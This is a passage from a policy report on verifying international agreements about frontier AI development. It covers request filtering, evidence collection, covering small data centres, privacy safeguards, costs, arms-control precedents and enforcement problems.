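Doing better would require reading every request. AI companies already do this to some extent. Anthropic's Clio, which Cankaya cites, analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only high-level summaries. An agreement could require the owner to run an approved filter on every request, and the verifier could use its replays to confirm that the filter had run. The filter would need to be extraordinarily accurate, because wrongly flagging even one request in a million would produce 8,500 false alarms a day.

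### How much evidence to collect

Cankaya would not accept the lightest checks for agreement (a), because Cankaya thinks totals such as the number of training operations, or the share of computing used for training, reveal too little about secret development. Cankaya wants the system to capture evidence that identifies every computation, even though the verifier will examine only a sample. This detail is needed because one rule Cankaya has in mind would require frontier models to reason in text that people can read, and totals could not show whether they do. Cankaya also expects the rules to change and wants a system that can check new ones without new hardware.

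Cankaya asks readers whether recording everything attempts too much. For a reporting rule it probably does, because such a rule concerns a total. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, says some tools serve several rules and others only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. If nobody answers, recording everything is the safer engineering choice, but the owner would have to accept the most intrusive evidence before anyone knows whether the rules will need it.

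Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development, and argue that physical access can often stand in for the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a deeper kind of access, in which developers submit all the code for permitted training and inspectors check it for new methods. This would need few new devices, but inspectors would see what companies most want to keep from rivals. Access can replace technology only where the host can tolerate what inspectors learn, so the argument is stronger for chip counts than for code.

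*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if governments adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its scheme combines simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that runs confidential computations. The forecast is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can spread training across small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover even that work. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after the five years.

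*Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that good verification avoids this kind of worst-case thinking and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. A system that could withstand the world-class hackers Cankaya assumes would withstand anyone else, but governments may never install one if they have to wait until it meets that standard. However, an AI model can be sent out over a network, a risk that nuclear inspectors rarely had to consider with the objects they inspected.

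To deal with uncertainty, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. They expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until research advances substantially, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. This is a reason to add staff interviews at the example site before a second set of instruments. The interviews would cost very little and would not interrupt the service, though nobody knows how often they would work.

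The newest contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western scholars (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. In this report's terms, inspections and interviews would most naturally count as oversight, cryptographic proofs as proof, and taps or bandwidth caps as infrastructure. Agreement (a) would then rely mainly on oversight, (b) on infrastructure, and (c) on infrastructure together with either proofs or an audit environment. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing, with officials and companies involved. They also want both countries to be able to trust the research itself, which matters because each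 will initially be suspicious of a device designed entirely by the other.

### Sparing small developers

The large-scale threshold that Baker and colleagues propose makes sense for a rule about training. A start-up with 1,000 accelerators would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 operations, so a verifier enforcing agreement (a) could ignore most small firms.

A threshold also spares small sites a disproportionate cost. Three racks of audit computers would add about 0.2 per cent to the cost of the example site's hardware, but more than 20 per cent at a site with 1,000 accelerators.

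Rules about use are different because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At the example fleet's rate, one rack of 72 accelerators can answer 6 million requests a day. An owner bound by agreement (c) could pass every check at its main site while running an untested model in a rented room. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore concludes that a check that chips do only permitted work gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters.

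About 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A. A rule limited to these sites would miss the remaining 1 per cent, which by Epoch AI's figures came to some 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice as many chips as the example site has. These chips pose little danger while scattered among thousands of universities and small companies, but a government able to link them could train a frontier model. This is why the Oxford report and Scher and Thiergart both expect a strict treaty to cover fairly small sites.

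### Guards against misuse

Extending coverage also gives the verifier more power. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. Their main safeguards are limiting verification to large-scale computing, using methods that keep data confidential, vetting taps and sensors closely, and requiring several parties to approve before anyone uses a monitoring device to enforce a rule.

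Agreement (c) needs the strongest safeguards. Cankaya wants the audit computers to be programmable and to re-examine old records with better software, so that anyone who cheats has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. That would also let a government search a year of private conversations for something that was legal when the user typed it. A ban on covert influence campaigns, one of Cankaya's examples, could come to include ordinary political criticism.

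In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted processor can check that both the prover and the verifier have signed a program before it runs. This protects each government from the other, but it doesn't protect users if both governments want the search. An agreement could also make the list of banned uses public, require the owner to delete records after a fixed period, and give an independent body a veto over new programs. Deleting records early would weaken the later rechecks that Cankaya values, so negotiators would have to choose how much deterrence to give up for privacy.

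### Who pays, and what comes first

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware under Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For hardware worth $5.6 billion, that is $6 million to $56 million, which roughly agrees with the estimate for agreement (c).

Nobody has settled who would pay. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could fund the research, with companies volunteering for pilots. They also see a commercial reason for companies to contribute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If a seller could show how its customers used the chips, governments might replace some blanket bans with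 narrower rules, and the seller would gain revenue from the extra sales.

Cheaper monitoring may also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two countries. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond and requires more monitoring. In one calibration, verified safety research by both sides keeps the pause workable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it workable until month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the direction of the results is plausible and suggests that checks adequate in the first year may be too light by the third.

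Some verification steps need no treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to see which would transfer to AI. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's version collects news, papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible, and gives compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because no agency has the power to demand them.

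That last rating shows how far technical and political readiness can differ. Counting chips is the method Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, and agreement (a) cannot work without it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Governments could naturally start with an inventory of large sites, then add power meters and a few trial taps. Agreement (c) would come last, after companies had seen how the simpler equipment behaved.

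MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose much less in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks such as cyberattacks, excluding export controls and access to American models, and they oppose turning it into arms-control negotiations. The database and voluntary reporting would fit within such a dialogue, but none of the three agreements would.

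The history of arms control gives some support to modest expectations. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using the number of checks, the depth of access and four other features. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest. Wan and colleagues attribute the many exceptions to politics. They say the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while treaties with many members ended up with weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, though readers can change the weights in an online tool.

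They expect AI agreements to rely mainly on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, and they expect deep access to models and training data to be much harder to obtain. That resembles agreement (a) far more than (c). A deal between the United States and China alone might allow more intrusion, since it would have the symmetry that produced the strictest nuclear treaties.

### Whether anyone would act on the findings

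Critics of Plan A doubt that officials would interpret the evidence from monitoring well. An official has to judge whether a gap in the accounts is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project, and may have strong reasons to prefer the harmless explanation. The plan's own failure scenarios include cases where the monitoring works but people explain away its warnings, because regulators defer too much to companies or because leaders who want their project to succeed underestimate the risks.

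Cankaya warns against escalating over ambiguous technical signs, citing the overconfident intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A government looking for an excuse to escalate could treat any of the example site's false alarms as proof of bad faith.

Enforcement inside a country may also be unreliable. *Local detours on a narrow path* observes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone an international treaty. It also notes that IAEA inspectors work in China alongside two national nuclear bodies, and that this arrangement has produced a working system of technical checks even though both bodies sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party. Enforcement is also difficult for American regulators, because they would have to discipline companies that are central to the country's economic and military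 plans.

Negotiators can remove some of the discretion in advance. Under nuclear safeguards, refusing an inspection is a breach, so nobody has to prove what the state was hiding. An AI agreement could treat a missing record or a blocked cable inspection the same way. That would settle the clearest cases under all three agreements. It would help much less with 800 accelerators that might be training a model, because someone would still have to judge whether they are and then persuade a government to act.
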